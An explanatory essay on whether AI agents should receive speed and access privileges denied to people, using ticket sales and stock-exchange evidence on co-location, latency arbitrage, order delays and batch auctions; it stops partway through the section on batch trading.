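# Should AI Agents Receive Speed and Access Privileges Denied to Human Participants?

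## What speed and access privileges are, and how to judge them

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes actions such as searching, buying or filing for a person or firm, called its principal. Agents increasingly deal with the same institutions as people. Concert fans already ask AI tools to find them seats, and the ticket sellers SeatGeek and Ticketmaster offer such tools themselves, according to PYMNTS's *Concert Fans Put AI in Charge of the Tickets Search* (2026). In November 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, a feature that lets agents help users choose products and complete purchases. Wilson (2026), in *Your next customer may be an AI agent. Is your business ready?*, concludes that businesses must now prepare to serve agents as well as people.

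A person and an agent may ask the same institution for the same thing at the same moment, such as a seat, a refund or a block of shares. The institution can often serve the agent first. Its computers can answer a program while the person is still loading a page, and it can build a channel that only programs can use. It can also slow the agent down or turn it away. Stock exchanges have faced this choice for some twenty years, and shops, banks, governments and AI companies now face it too.

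A speed privilege lets some participants act, or receive information, sooner than others. Exchanges sell one when they rent out space beside their own computers, a practice called co-location. An access privilege lets some participants use a channel, function or price that others cannot. For example, a shop might open an API (an interface that lets one program use another's service directly, without a web page) only to approved agents. The same arrangement can be both, since a request through an API usually arrives sooner than one that a person types into a form. People also hold an access privilege when a website blocks agents, as Amazon has sought to do with the shopping agent of the AI company Perplexity.

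Institutions have practical reasons to treat agents differently from people. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect websites to offer agents fast, data-rich endpoints alongside ordinary pages for people. Separate endpoints let a site identify agents, cap their requests and charge them for the traffic they cause. They also make it harder for an agent's principal to inspect a dealing, because it takes place between two programs.

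### How a stock exchange decides who trades first

Exchanges show how priority works more clearly than shops do, because their rules for who comes first are exact. An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell a share that have not yet been matched. Poser's *Market Makers in Financial Markets*, a paper from the New York Stock Exchange, gives an example with three orders to buy and three to sell. The order numbers can be read as the sequence in which the orders arrived.

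| Order | Side | Shares | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Sell | 100 | $100.10 |
| 3 | Sell | 200 | $100.05 |
| 4 | Sell | 350 | $100.02 |
| 1 | Buy | 200 | $100.00 |
| 5 | Buy | 300 | $100.00 |
| 6 | Buy | 100 | $99.98 |

The highest price on the buying side, $100.00, is the bid (*b*). The lowest price on the selling side, $100.02, is the ask (*a*). *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) defines the spread as *a* − *b*, here two cents, and the mid price as (*a* + *b*)/2, here $100.01. The spread is a cost to anyone in a hurry. A person who buys 100 shares from order 4 and immediately sells them to order 1 loses $2. The spread can be tiny for heavily traded shares. A snapshot of the Microsoft order book in *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) has a bid of $24.062 and an ask of $24.069.

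Most exchanges rank orders by price-time priority. The best price trades first, so order 4 is first among the sellers even though orders 2 and 3 arrived earlier. At equal prices, the earliest order trades first. If someone now sends an order to sell 400 shares at $99.98 or better, order 1 buys its full 200 shares and order 5 buys the other 200, 100 fewer than it wanted. Had order 5 arrived just before order 1, it would have bought all 300 and order 1 only 100. *A continuous and efficient fundamental price on the discrete order book grid* (2016) compares this kind of order book to a queue, and a fraction of a second can decide an order's place in it.

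Many of the orders in a real book come from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference. Suppose orders 3 and 5 belong to a market maker. After the trade above, it holds 200 shares bought at $100.00 each. Selling them at $100.02 would earn $4, but the new order would wait behind the 350 shares of order 4. An order at $100.01 would go straight to the front and earn $2, and the next buyer would pay a cent less per share. Competition of this kind narrows the spread.

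The market maker can also lose. If the incoming sell order is for 1,000 shares, it fills all the buy orders, which total 600 shares, and the remaining 400 stay in the book as an offer to sell at $99.98. The market maker now holds 300 shares that it bought at $100.00, and selling them at $99.98 would lose it $6. Economists call this adverse selection when the seller had newer information, such as bad news about the company. Part of the spread compensates market makers for this risk. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, traces this idea to a 1985 model by Glosten and Milgrom.

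Traders may cancel an order at any time before it trades, so a market maker who gets the news first can avoid a loss by cancelling its outdated quotes. In principle, the effect of a speed privilege on ordinary investors therefore depends on who holds it. Faster market makers can quote a narrower spread, while faster traders who trade against those quotes push the spread wider.

### When one user's speed costs another user something

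In the example of the 400 shares, every share that order 5 gained by arriving earlier was a share that order 1 lost. Economists call a resource rival when one party's use takes it away from another. If 150 fans each want one of 100 concert tickets at a fixed price, a faster buyer displaces a slower one, and 50 fans miss the show however the box office sells the tickets. A public document is non-rival, because an agent that reads a 300-page planning report in seconds takes nothing away from a resident who needs a week to read it.

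An order book is less rival than the box office. A trader who comes late can still move to the front by offering a better price, and whoever trades with that order gains from the improvement. Among orders at the same price, arriving earlier only changes who gets the trade. When ticket prices are fixed, buyers can compete only on arrival time, and the competition is heavy. One ticketing platform blocked more than 40 million attempts by bots in a month, according to UK government research cited in *The bots are stealing the last human part of music* (Anderson, 2026). A simple script can hold a place in a queue, so a ticket bot need not be an AI agent, but agents give the same ability to anyone who can describe the ticket they want.

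Aldridge lists technical standards now in use that let an agent reach a tool, pay for it and identify itself, but finds none that specifies who gets a resource when many agents want the same one.

Few resources are entirely non-rival, however. Reading the planning report takes nothing from other readers, but the server that delivers it has limited capacity, and heavy automated traffic costs its owner money. Shahidi and colleagues point to a feature from Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, that lets site owners charge agents per visit. They see the same problem in hiring. A tailored application takes an agent's principal almost no time or money, so applications multiply and compete for recruiters' scarce attention. Timing can also matter. Anyone may read a published crop forecast, but traders who read it a second early can trade on it before the others, and those trades are rival.

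### Who is compared with whom

Arguments about agents often fail to separate three comparisons: a machine against a human, a person who has an agent against a person who has none, and a strong agent against a weak one. In the example of the 150 fans, these comparisons can give very different answers if the box office serves agents before people and chance decides the order among equals.

If 150 fans want 100 seats and all have the same agent, the gap between machine and human is as wide as it can be, because nobody who types by hand will get a seat. Yet each fan still has a two-in-three chance of a ticket, the same as if no one had an agent. If only 75 fans have agents, those 75 are sure of a seat, and the other 75 compete for the remaining 25, a one-in-three chance. If all 150 have agents but 50 pay for a faster one, those 50 are sure of a seat, and the other 100 each have a one-in-two chance.

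Any seats or money an agent wins go to its principal, so a contest between software and people does not by itself show much about who gains. The contest still matters in two ways. First, some people will not use an agent, for ethical or practical reasons, and a system that favours machines is worse for them. Second, Manic (2026) observes in *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways* that an agent will do things for a customer that the customer would not do. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental and keeps many such negotiations going at once.

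In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) call the gap between people with and without agents a difference in availability. They worry in particular that if public services adapt their procedures to agents, citizens without one may fall behind. They also describe how agents provided as a public good could fill in forms and pursue entitlements for people who now fail to get through the paperwork. Much therefore depends on whether the people the present system serves worst would get an agent.

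The same paper distinguishes agents by quality and quantity. Quality covers reasoning, reliability, access to tools and the agent's own speed. Quantity is the number of agents that one principal can run. Having many good agents gives a principal a greater advantage than quality or quantity alone. Even when people use identical agents, some can get better results because they are better at instructing them.

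An institution's rules can also make an agent strong or weak. Shahidi and colleagues contrast the agent a user brings with the "bowling-shoe" agent a platform lends out. The platform's agent has privileged data and quick responses but may steer the user towards what suits the platform. The user's own agent is more likely to serve the user's interests and can compare rival sites, but the platform may slow it down or restrict its access. A fast agent and a slow one may therefore run on the same model and differ in speed because of the privileges the platform grants them.

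### Three standards of fairness

One standard is that the same rules apply to everyone. Price-time priority meets it, since earlier orders at the same price trade first whoever sent them, and so does a published fee that anyone may pay. Outsiders can check whether the rules are the same, but a rule can treat all accounts alike while the people behind them differ greatly. A limit per customer, for example, is an equal rule only if one customer cannot pose as many. In October 2026, US authorities sued the ticket reseller REPS & Co., alleging that it opened thousands of accounts to get around purchase limits and resold tickets for a profit of more than $120 million (Houghton, 2026, *Live Music Industry News*).

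Lotteries have the same difficulty. They remove the value of speed, but they reward whoever submits the most entries. ifanr's *500 万人抽签看陈奕迅，AI 会终结「抢票时代」吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, considers whether lotteries will prove the fairer method once agents are common, using the example of a run of shows by the singer Eason Chan that drew 4.96 million entries for a little over 20,000 tickets. The British singer RAYE scrapped her original presale process in October 2026 after 1.8 million sign-ups for 5,000 tickets, which she blamed on scalpers with AI bots, according to IBTimes UK's *RAYE Changes Ticket Pre-Sale After 'AI Bots' and Scalpers Flood Sign-Ups* (2026).

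Under a more demanding standard, everyone must have the same real chance to obtain the advantage, taking account of money, skill and equipment. A free agent that works on any phone might pass. A fast connection that anyone may rent, but only large firms can afford, would not, although it satisfies the standard of equal rules. The objection to the more demanding standard is that, when resources are rival, giving everyone an advantage can leave everyone slightly worse off. If all 150 fans have the same agent, each has the same chance as they had without agents, but each has also paid for the agent.

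The remaining standard asks whether those who end up worst off could accept the arrangement. It owes much to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that social and economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. Sharp and colleagues draw on Rawls in suggesting that agents may become a means to whatever a person values, which would make their distribution a matter of justice. Under this standard, a slow investor might accept trading behind faster ones in return for a narrower spread. The 75 fans without agents, whose chance of a ticket fell from two in three to one in three, received nothing to make up for the loss. They might have accepted the arrangement if fees from the fast lane had cut the price of every ticket.

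The difficulty is deciding what the worst off should compare their position with. A slow investor may be better off than if there were no fast traders, but worse off than if the exchange had sold speed on other terms.

### Whether the system holds up under stress

An arrangement can meet any of these standards on an ordinary day and still fail when demand surges or prices fall. Judging its stability means asking whether it still works under those conditions and who bears the loss if it does not.

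One danger is overload. In October 2026 the country singer Garth Brooks added a matinee in Kansas City, and more than 90,000 users joined the queue when sales opened. Brooks's team says that most were bots, which held seats across the floor and lower bowl so that fans could not buy them. The ticket company and the venue stopped the sale, and Brooks cancelled the show (Hypebot, *The Bots Are Winning. Now Concerts Are Getting Canceled*, 2026). Fans who had bought tickets got refunds.

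Privileged participants may also withdraw when others most need them. A market maker that has no duty to quote can stop whenever quoting becomes unprofitable. Poser cites research in which automated traders, during extreme stress, offered less to trade and charged more for it. Poser's employer, the New York Stock Exchange, has an interest in this point because it promotes its own market makers, who do have duties, but the $6 loss in the small order book clearly shows the incentive to withdraw. Narrow spreads on calm days are therefore weak evidence of how a privilege affects trading under stress.

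Agents that run on the same underlying model add a danger of their own, because they may all make the same error at once. Aldridge describes a 1993 experiment in which Gode and Sunder let computer traders bid at random in a market, restricted only from trading at a loss. The market came close to the efficiency that human traders achieved, which suggested that good rules can make up for poor traders. Aldridge argues that this result depends on the traders' errors being independent.

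## Co-location: renting space beside the exchange's computers

When orders have the same price, the earliest trades first, so a trader gains by being close to the matching engine, the computer on which an exchange pairs buyers with sellers. A firm that buys co-location rents a rack in the exchange's data centre, installs its own servers there and connects them to the matching engine by cable. At NASDAQ OMX Stockholm, the main Swedish exchange, the package also includes server cages, electricity and maintenance, according to *Trading Fast and Slow* (Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues, 2013), a draft study of that market.

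Light travels about 200 metres through optical fibre in a microsecond (a millionth of a second). A firm connected by 50 kilometres of fibre therefore learns of a price change at least 250 microseconds after it happens, and its reply takes another 250 to reach the exchange. For a firm with 50 metres of cable inside the data centre, the round trip takes half a microsecond. The delay between an event and a participant's response reaching the system is called latency, and the computers at each end add to it. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to something on a screen, 500 times as long as the 50-kilometre round trip, so co-location would give a human trader almost no benefit and mainly gives some programs an advantage over slightly slower ones.

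Even inside the building, 40 extra metres of cable add a fifth of a microsecond of delay. Many exchanges therefore give every tenant the same length of cable, coiling up the excess for the nearest cabinets. They then openly sell connections in tiers of different speeds. Stockholm's exchange introduced its first co-location service in February 2010 and a faster one in March 2011. In September 2012 it added a third, which it advertised as cutting the time between sending an order and receiving confirmation by more than 20%. This gave traders four possible speeds, counting the speed without co-location.

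### The argument over equal terms

An exchange that wants to sell co-location must first file the terms with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, and obtain approval. In a concept release, a paper that asks for public comment before the agency proposes any rule, the SEC (2010) interpreted the law as requiring that the terms not be "unfairly discriminatory" and that the fees be reasonable and equitably allocated. The law thus allows an exchange to treat customers differently if the difference is fair, and the obvious justification is a published fee that anyone may pay.

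The release, which came out in January, consisted largely of questions. The SEC asked whether it was fair for some to pay for better access than others could afford, whether the fees shut out smaller firms, and whether brokers could use co-location for their customers. It also asked whether exchanges could guarantee equal latency to everyone who bought comparable services, and whether they should publish how fast their fastest customers were. It raised the possibility of a ban, but also the problem that landlords outside its authority might rent out space next door. Finally, it asked whether co-located firms should have obligations about how they traded, as specialists did. Specialists were the firms that once managed trading in each share on the exchange floor, and they had these obligations in return for their privileged position.

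Hudson River Trading (2010), one of the firms that replied, trades with its own automated strategies. It argued that if co-location were banned, firms would negotiate privately for space nearby, and established firms would have the contacts to get it. An official service with published prices, it said, offers everyone the same deal. Even if prices were high, it thought charging them was the fairest way to share limited space, because the space goes to those who value it most, newcomers willing to pay can still get some, and the exchange has a reason to build more. It denied that receiving data sooner is a special advantage "if everyone is allowed to do so".

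The financial data company Bloomberg drew a different conclusion from the same scarcity. In its letter, Bloomberg (2010) likened places in the data centre to slots at LaGuardia, a busy New York airport, and argued that the first subscribers would become entrenched and shut out future competitors. It proposed forbidding the closest positions, if necessary, so that everyone would be a little further away and latecomers could still find room. Bloomberg, itself a data vendor, also asked for places for vendors, which would pass prices on quickly to smaller clients.

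Hudson River Trading and Bloomberg both opposed trading duties. Hudson River Trading said that customers' orders would probably not satisfy the duties, so brokers could no longer offer co-location to their customers. Bloomberg said that the duties of specialists had failed in practice. The SEC had brought proceedings against all seven specialist firms remaining at the New York Stock Exchange, and the firms paid more than $247 million in total.

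Co-location at a published price meets the standard of equal rules but hardly that of a real chance. The two letters show why this is hard to fix through price. A low price lets the firms that arrive first fill the hall, as Bloomberg feared, while a price high enough to keep space free for newcomers excludes those without much money. Equal-length cables achieve part of what Bloomberg wanted by preventing any tenant from gaining an advantage by being closer, but they do not help firms that cannot afford to rent space.

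Hudson River Trading conceded that an investor who trades small amounts a few times a year could not benefit from renting a rack. Such an investor could still gain if faster professional traders improved the market for everyone, or if a co-located broker used its speed for its customers' orders. Economists have since tested both possibilities.

### What a faster tier did to the Stockholm market

For their draft, Brogaard and colleagues obtained every order message that traders sent to the Stockholm exchange for the thirty shares in Sweden's leading index. They also had a list of which accounts subscribed to each tier of co-location. They compared four weeks before the September 2012 upgrade with four weeks in October, leaving out the two weeks in between to allow time for firms to test their systems.

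Brogaard and colleagues report in their summary of the final paper that the effective spread, which measures how far trade prices lie from the mid price, fell by 2.0% after the upgrade. On a trade of 500,000 kronor (about $75,000 at the time), it fell from 420 kronor to 412, a saving of about $1.20. Depth, the amount on offer at the best prices, rose by 8%, so the average trade size needed to move the price rose from 761,000 kronor to 822,000. These gains are small, but they go to anyone who trades at the quoted prices.

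The firms that bought the upgrade were mainly market makers. A market maker that has just bought many shares will lose money if the price falls, so it usually bids less competitively until it has sold some. A faster connection lets it reduce its holdings sooner, so it can keep quoting good prices to both buyers and sellers. In the published version, Brogaard and colleagues (2015) find that the upgraded firms stayed competitive at the best prices even when their holdings were in the largest tenth. Upgraded firms also lost less to better-informed traders, but Brogaard and colleagues think the market improved mainly because the firms could manage their holdings more easily.

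The before-and-after comparison in the draft has weaknesses, some of which Brogaard and colleagues acknowledge. On 27 September the exchange also began letting traders change the price of an existing order without cancelling it, which may have improved quoting too. The exchange handled only about 60% of trading in these shares, which were among the largest in Sweden. Short-term volatility did not change, but data from four weeks on either side of the upgrade cannot show how co-located firms would behave in a crisis.

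Evidence from other markets is mixed. Boehmer, Fong and Wu studied the arrival of co-location at 39 exchanges and found that trading became cheaper but prices became more volatile. Frino, Mollica and Webb found narrower spreads and greater depth in Australia. Menkveld and Zoican studied the Nordic exchanges' earlier upgrade in 2010, which introduced a new trading system and the first co-location service together, and found that adverse selection increased.

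In the abstract of their 2013 draft, Brogaard and colleagues wrote that traders without co-location incurred higher adverse selection costs after the upgrade. The abstract of the published paper omits that finding and reports that liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, improved even for these traders. Both findings could be true. An investor who buys at the best available price pays less when the spread narrows, while one who posts a quote and waits may lose more often to someone who sees the news first.

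However, the draft's detailed results only weakly support the claim that the upgrade did harm. Traders on the older co-location tiers inflicted larger losses than before when they hit other people's quotes, but traders who had bought the upgrade mostly inflicted smaller ones, the opposite of what the economists had expected. They later state that adverse selection costs fell for every group except the co-located traders who had not upgraded.

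The draft contains firmer evidence of a standing gap between traders with and without co-location. Five seconds after a co-located trader bought at the quoted price in October 2012, the mid price was on average 0.47 basis points (hundredths of one per cent) above what the trader had paid. For other buyers it was more than 0.4 basis points below. Co-located traders also did better when someone traded against their quotes. Five minutes later they were still 0.13 basis points ahead, while others were 0.65 behind. The upgrade may have made trading cheaper for everyone while leaving the slower traders at a disadvantage.

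### Why a small lead is worth so much

Traders who buy the same connection may not benefit equally, because the gains go largely to whoever is first. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) studied 16 high-frequency traders, firms that use very fast programs to trade in large volumes and hold each position briefly. The data, from the Swedish financial regulator, cover trading in 25 large shares on all venues from 2010 to 2014.

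To measure a firm's speed, they looked for cases where someone traded against one of its waiting orders and the firm then sent an order to trade immediately in the same share on the same exchange. The shortest gaps between the two trades show how fast the firm can react. The fastest firm took about 62 microseconds in 2010 and about 10 in 2014. Light travels only two kilometres through fibre in 10 microseconds, so by 2014 a firm more than a kilometre from the matching engine could not have matched the leader, however good its computers were.

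Baron and colleagues found that a firm's speed relative to its rivals, rather than its absolute speed, explained its revenue. The five fastest firms, and above all the single fastest, earned much more than the others because they reached more of the profitable trades first, not because they made more on each krona traded. The median firm took in about 7,000 kronor a day from these shares (some $900), against about 61,000 for a firm at the 90th percentile.

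Fast firms might also be better run in other ways, so the economists looked at what happened when the Stockholm exchange sold faster connections in March 2011 and September 2012. Firms that moved up the speed ranking after an upgrade improved their results compared with firms that moved down. This is good evidence that rank itself matters, although firms chose for themselves whether to upgrade. The figures are for revenue and leave out the cost of the technology, but among five firms that publish accounts, the economists found no sign that higher revenue went with higher costs.

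These results weaken the equal-terms defence even among firms that can afford to pay. If every firm buys the fastest tier, the exchange collects more fees, but only one firm can be first, so all of them have a reason to keep spending on speed. Revenue stayed concentrated in a few firms over the five years. New firms entered, but they tended to be slower, earn less and leave more often. Bloomberg had predicted that a shortage of slots would entrench the leading firms, but in Sweden the leaders were entrenched while the exchange was still selling new connections and firms were competing to be faster than one another.

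### Whether a broker's speed reaches its customers

The more important part of Hudson River Trading's defence is its suggestion that brokers could spread the cost of a rack over many customers, since most investors trade through brokers. This was hardly happening in Stockholm in October 2012, when co-located accounts carried out 40.6% of trading volume for themselves and only 0.7% for clients, according to the 2013 draft.

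In June 2026, Sagade, Scharnowski and Westheide published *Broker colocation and the execution costs of customer and proprietary orders*, which tests the suggestion directly. It uses records that the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, collected on 22 trading days in May 2013. The records show which broker sent each order, whether the broker was trading for a customer or for itself, and whether it rented co-location at the exchange.

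Large investors rarely send a large order all at once, because other traders would notice it and move their prices. Their brokers split it into many small ones. The records do not show which small orders belong together, so Sagade and colleagues reconstructed the large ones. They counted one broker's unbroken run of purchases, or of sales, in one share as a single order if it came to at least €100,000 and lasted at least two hours. This gave 11,724 large orders from 139 brokers in 83 shares. The average order was worth about €570,000 and took five trading hours to complete.

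They measured the cost of each order against the mid price just before its first trade:

cost = (average price ÷ starting mid price − 1) × *Q*

Here *Q* is 1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale. If the mid price is €10.000 when a broker starts buying and the broker pays €10.006 on average, the cost is 6 basis points, or about €340 on an order of average size.

Sagade and colleagues found that customers' orders cost 4.7 basis points more than brokers' own orders in the same share on the same day, after adjusting for differences such as size, duration and time of day. Within the same broker, the gap was 8.7 basis points. They then estimated how the cost of each kind of order changed with co-location.

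| Change in cost associated with co-location (basis points) | Brokers' own orders | Customers' orders |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing different brokers | −6.3 | +2.6 |
| Comparing the same broker at different exchanges | −8.4 | +0.6 |

The figures for customers add the estimated saving on brokers' own orders to the estimated extra cost of customers' orders at co-located brokers. In the comparison within brokers, that sum is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without co-location, the two kinds of order did not differ clearly in cost. Co-location therefore went with a substantial saving for brokers but no detectable saving for their customers. The pattern was not limited to a few bad brokers. Eighteen brokers traded both for themselves and for customers at exchanges where they were co-located, and customers' orders cost more at 14 of them.

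The saving on brokers' own orders also suggests who can realistically use co-location directly. A saving of 6.3 basis points on everything a trader bought and sold would be worth about €3 on a €5,000 purchase. It would be worth about €6,700 to the median broker, whose large orders in these shares came to €10.7 million that month, and about €182,000 to a broker at the 95th percentile. All three may face the same price for a rack. Only about 30% of the brokers rented co-location anywhere. A small investor can therefore share in the advantage only through an intermediary, and in these data the intermediaries' customers did not share in it.

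Sagade and colleagues tested whether customers got lower exchange fees or more predictable costs in return for a higher average cost. They found that customers' orders incurred higher fees than brokers' own orders and that their costs were no more predictable.

The evidence points instead to how closely brokers' programs watched the orders. Across brokers, co-located firms trading for themselves sent about 20 more orders per executed order than firms without co-location, a sign that they were constantly adjusting their orders to the market. Most of that difference disappeared for customers' orders. New orders and cancellations for customers of co-located brokers also bunched more strongly at ten-second intervals, as they would if a program ran on a timer instead of reacting to events. A connection that saves microseconds is of little use to a program that waits seconds before checking the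 market. Regular patterns may also help fast traders predict the rest of a large order and trade ahead of it.

Three explanations remain possible. Customers may choose unsuitable programs or settings. They may run their own or a third party's programs over the broker's connection. Or brokers may keep their better programs, equipment or attention for their own trading. The data are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and who should fix the problem depends on which is correct. In each case, the customer fails to benefit from a privilege that the broker holds. The same risk arises when software shops on a person's behalf.

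Sagade and colleagues do not claim to prove that co-location caused the gap. Nobody assigned orders to brokers at random, and a broker trading for itself may slow down or give up when the price moves against it, while a customer may insist on finishing. The records show what each broker traded but not how much it meant to trade. The researchers point out that the gap appears mainly among co-located orders, so a hidden difference in motives would have to be concentrated there. That could happen if brokers rented co-location at the exchanges where their own desks traded most opportunistically. The data also leave out off-exchange trading, and they are from 2013, so brokers may serve their customers better now.

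EU rules require brokers to seek the best result for their customers but leave them wide discretion in how they do it, and Sagade and colleagues do not accuse any broker of breaking them. They suggest that regulators could judge how a broker treats its customers by comparing their orders with the broker's own. The SEC asked in 2010 whether brokers gave customers tools as powerful as those they used for themselves. Existing rules do not require brokers to compare customers' orders with their own, and customers cannot easily do so because they do not see their broker's orders.

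## Speed races, and three ways exchanges responded

Exchanges can charge for co-location because the first trader to react to news earns much more than the second. Some of that money comes from market makers whose quotes the news has made out of date. Trading against such a quote before its owner can cancel it is known as sniping among traders and latency arbitrage among economists.

Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares at $10.01 and news then raises their value to $10.10. Whoever buys them at the old price gains 9 cents a share, or $90, at the market maker's expense. The market maker and nine equally fast firms see the news at the same moment. The market maker sends a cancellation and the other nine send orders to buy. The exchange's computer handles messages one at a time, and tiny random delays determine which arrives first. The market maker has a one in ten chance of being first,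 so it expects to lose 0.9 × $90 = $81. Each of the other firms has the same chance of gaining $90, so it expects to gain $9.

The market maker has to widen its spread to recover the $81 from investors who trade with it at quieter moments. It needs $90 in total, because it could instead stop quoting, join the snipers and expect to make $9 a race. If a share was worth $10.00 before the news, the market maker earns a cent by selling it at $10.01, so 9,000 shares of ordinary trade between races bring in the $90. If investors traded half as much, it would have to charge them almost two cents a share.

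Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame sniping races on the way exchanges process orders. In older models of adverse selection, a market maker loses to someone who knows more. In a sniping race, it loses even though everyone learns the same thing at the same time, because the exchange has to put the messages in some order and lets the first buyer have the old price. These races recur all day, for example when S&P 500 futures jump in Chicago and the quotes for every fund that tracks the index become out of date. Budish and his co-authors estimated that racing between the futures and one such fund was worth about $75 million a year.

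### Why every firm pays for speed

Suppose a faster connection goes on sale for $5 per race. The table shows a sniper's expected earnings per race, minus the cost of the connection if the sniper buys one.

| | The other firms keep the old connection | The other firms buy the faster one |
|---|---|---|
| **It keeps the old connection** | $9 | $0 |
| **It buys the faster one** | $85 | $4 |

A firm that upgrades alone wins every race and keeps $85 of the $90, while a firm that doesn't upgrade when the others do wins nothing. Buying is the better choice whatever the rivals do, so everyone buys, and each firm ends up with $4 instead of $9. A market maker has the same reason to buy, since a slow one loses the full $90 every time. Investors still pay $90 per race through the spread, but $50 of it now goes to connections that leave the ten firms as evenly matched as before. The firms will face the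 same choice with the next generation of equipment.

The speed race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off. The model assumes that rivals can catch up, but Baron and colleagues found that a few leading firms in Sweden stayed ahead for five years. The fastest firms may therefore keep more of the money than the model implies, though investors pay for the race in either case.

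### What the London Stock Exchange's messages showed

For years nobody could say how common such races were, because ordinary market data list only the orders that changed the order book, and a trader who arrives too late changes nothing. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) identified the losers using every message that passed between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the 350 shares in the FTSE 350 index. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain these messages. The data cover 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages, including notices that a purchase had failed or that a cancellation had come too late.

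The economists counted a race when at least two participants went after the same quote, some succeeded and some failed, and their messages arrived too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first. That window was typically about 180 microseconds, and they capped it at 500.

By this definition, an average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the share's trading day and accounted for 22% of its trading volume. In about 4% of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's systems.

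About 90% of races ended with someone taking the quote and 10% with its owner cancelling in time, the same odds as in the example of the ten firms. The match is partly a coincidence, because the average London race had only 3.3 participants and in most races nobody tried to cancel, which suggests that many of the owners were too slow to compete. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of wins and of losses. They did about 80% of the taking in races but had posted only 42% of the quotes that traders took, so on balance they made money from slower participants.

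The average race was worth about £2, and in one in five the winner lost money within a second. Spread over all other trading, the races cost investors about half a basis point, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating sniping would cut the cost of trading at the quoted prices by 17%. They estimate that the races are worth about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion).

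The 17% figure is a calculation that assumes market makers would pass on all their savings, and the global figure is based on nine weeks at one exchange. The measurements are much harder to dispute. The economists quote a lobbyist for high-frequency traders who called widespread latency arbitrage a myth, and the measurements are evidence against that claim. The economists also conclude that the cost is too small for ordinary households to worry about when saving for retirement. Large investors have more reason to care because they trade in far greater volumes.

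### Delaying orders

IEX, which became a US stock exchange in 2016, holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds, the time light takes to travel 70 kilometres through optical fibre. The delay does not help the market maker in the example, because its cancellation and the nine orders to buy all wait equally long. The cancellation still arrives first one time in ten.

The delay protects only pegged orders, which the exchange reprices automatically when the best prices elsewhere change, and not fixed-price orders that traders update themselves. IEX's own computers receive those outside prices without the 350-microsecond delay, so they can reprice a pegged order before a sniper's message gets through. An investor without fast equipment can get this protection by choosing a pegged order.

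In 2019 the exchange operator Cboe proposed a delay that would protect fixed prices too. On its exchange EDGA, an incoming order that could trade immediately would wait up to four milliseconds (thousandths of a second), while the owner of a waiting quote could cancel it or change its price without delay. Cboe based the length on the distance from Chicago, where news of a futures trade takes 4.005 milliseconds to reach New Jersey by microwave and 7.75 by fibre. A sniper with a microwave link could send an order to EDGA before a market maker using fibre had heard the news. If EDGA held that order for four milliseconds, until 8.005 milliseconds after the trade, the market maker would have a quarter of a millisecond to cancel its quote. It would no longer need to recover its $81, and Cboe expected much of the saving to reach investors through competition.

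The SEC rejected EDGA's plan in February 2020, and *Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Change* (2020) explains why it treated the two delays differently. As with co-location, the exchange had to show that its rule was fair. In 2016 the SEC had accepted that a quote could still count as immediately available despite a very short delay, but had warned that it would look closely at any delay that applied only to some participants or order types. Because IEX delayed everyone's orders while EDGA openly meant to discriminate, EDGA had to justify the difference, and the SEC found its evidence insufficient.

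Cboe had offered no proof that snipers used microwaves while its market makers used fibre. It had analysed six securities without explaining why it chose them, and it wanted to delay orders in every share, including those with no connection to futures in Chicago. The SEC also objected that market makers would receive a privilege without any duty to quote in return. Small investors who posted quotes would gain little, since few could cancel within four milliseconds. Snipers could still trade against their quotes after the fastest firms had withdrawn theirs.

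Opponents mainly worried that market makers would use the pause against ordinary investors. A broker with a large order often sends parts of it to several exchanges at once. During the four milliseconds, a market maker on EDGA could see the trades on the other exchanges, guess that a similar order was waiting and withdraw its quote. Canada's TSX Alpha exchange already had a one-sided delay of one to three milliseconds. Citadel Securities, a large market maker that opposed the plan, calculated that when a burst of orders used up the shares at a given price, 70–80% of the volume quoted on Alpha disappeared without trading, compared with 20–30% on other exchanges.

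Cboe replied that Canadian regulators had found no harm to the market as a whole. One opponent answered that the same study showed higher costs for large investors. The SEC thought the Canadian evidence had little bearing on a fixed delay in the very different American market. It ruled only that Cboe had not shown EDGA's delay to be fair, not that the delay would do harm, which left open whether a better-documented proposal could succeed.

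### Trading in batches

Budish, Cramton and Shim would remove the race instead of slowing it down. They propose that an exchange collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at once at a single price. The exchange would treat orders within the same interval as simultaneous, so arriving first within it would give no advantage.

In the example, the market maker nearly always has time to cancel. Suppose it is a full millisecond slower than the snipers. With an interval of 100 milliseconds, the news breaks too late for the market maker to react but early enough for the snipers only about one time in a hundred. Even then, the snipers have to outbid each other. A firm that offers $10.01 for the shares loses them to one that offers $10.02, and the bidding rises until all nine offer $10.09. The auction sets that price for everyone and splits the 1,000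 shares among the nine, about 111 each. The market maker sells shares worth $10.10 for $10.09 and loses $10 instead of $90.

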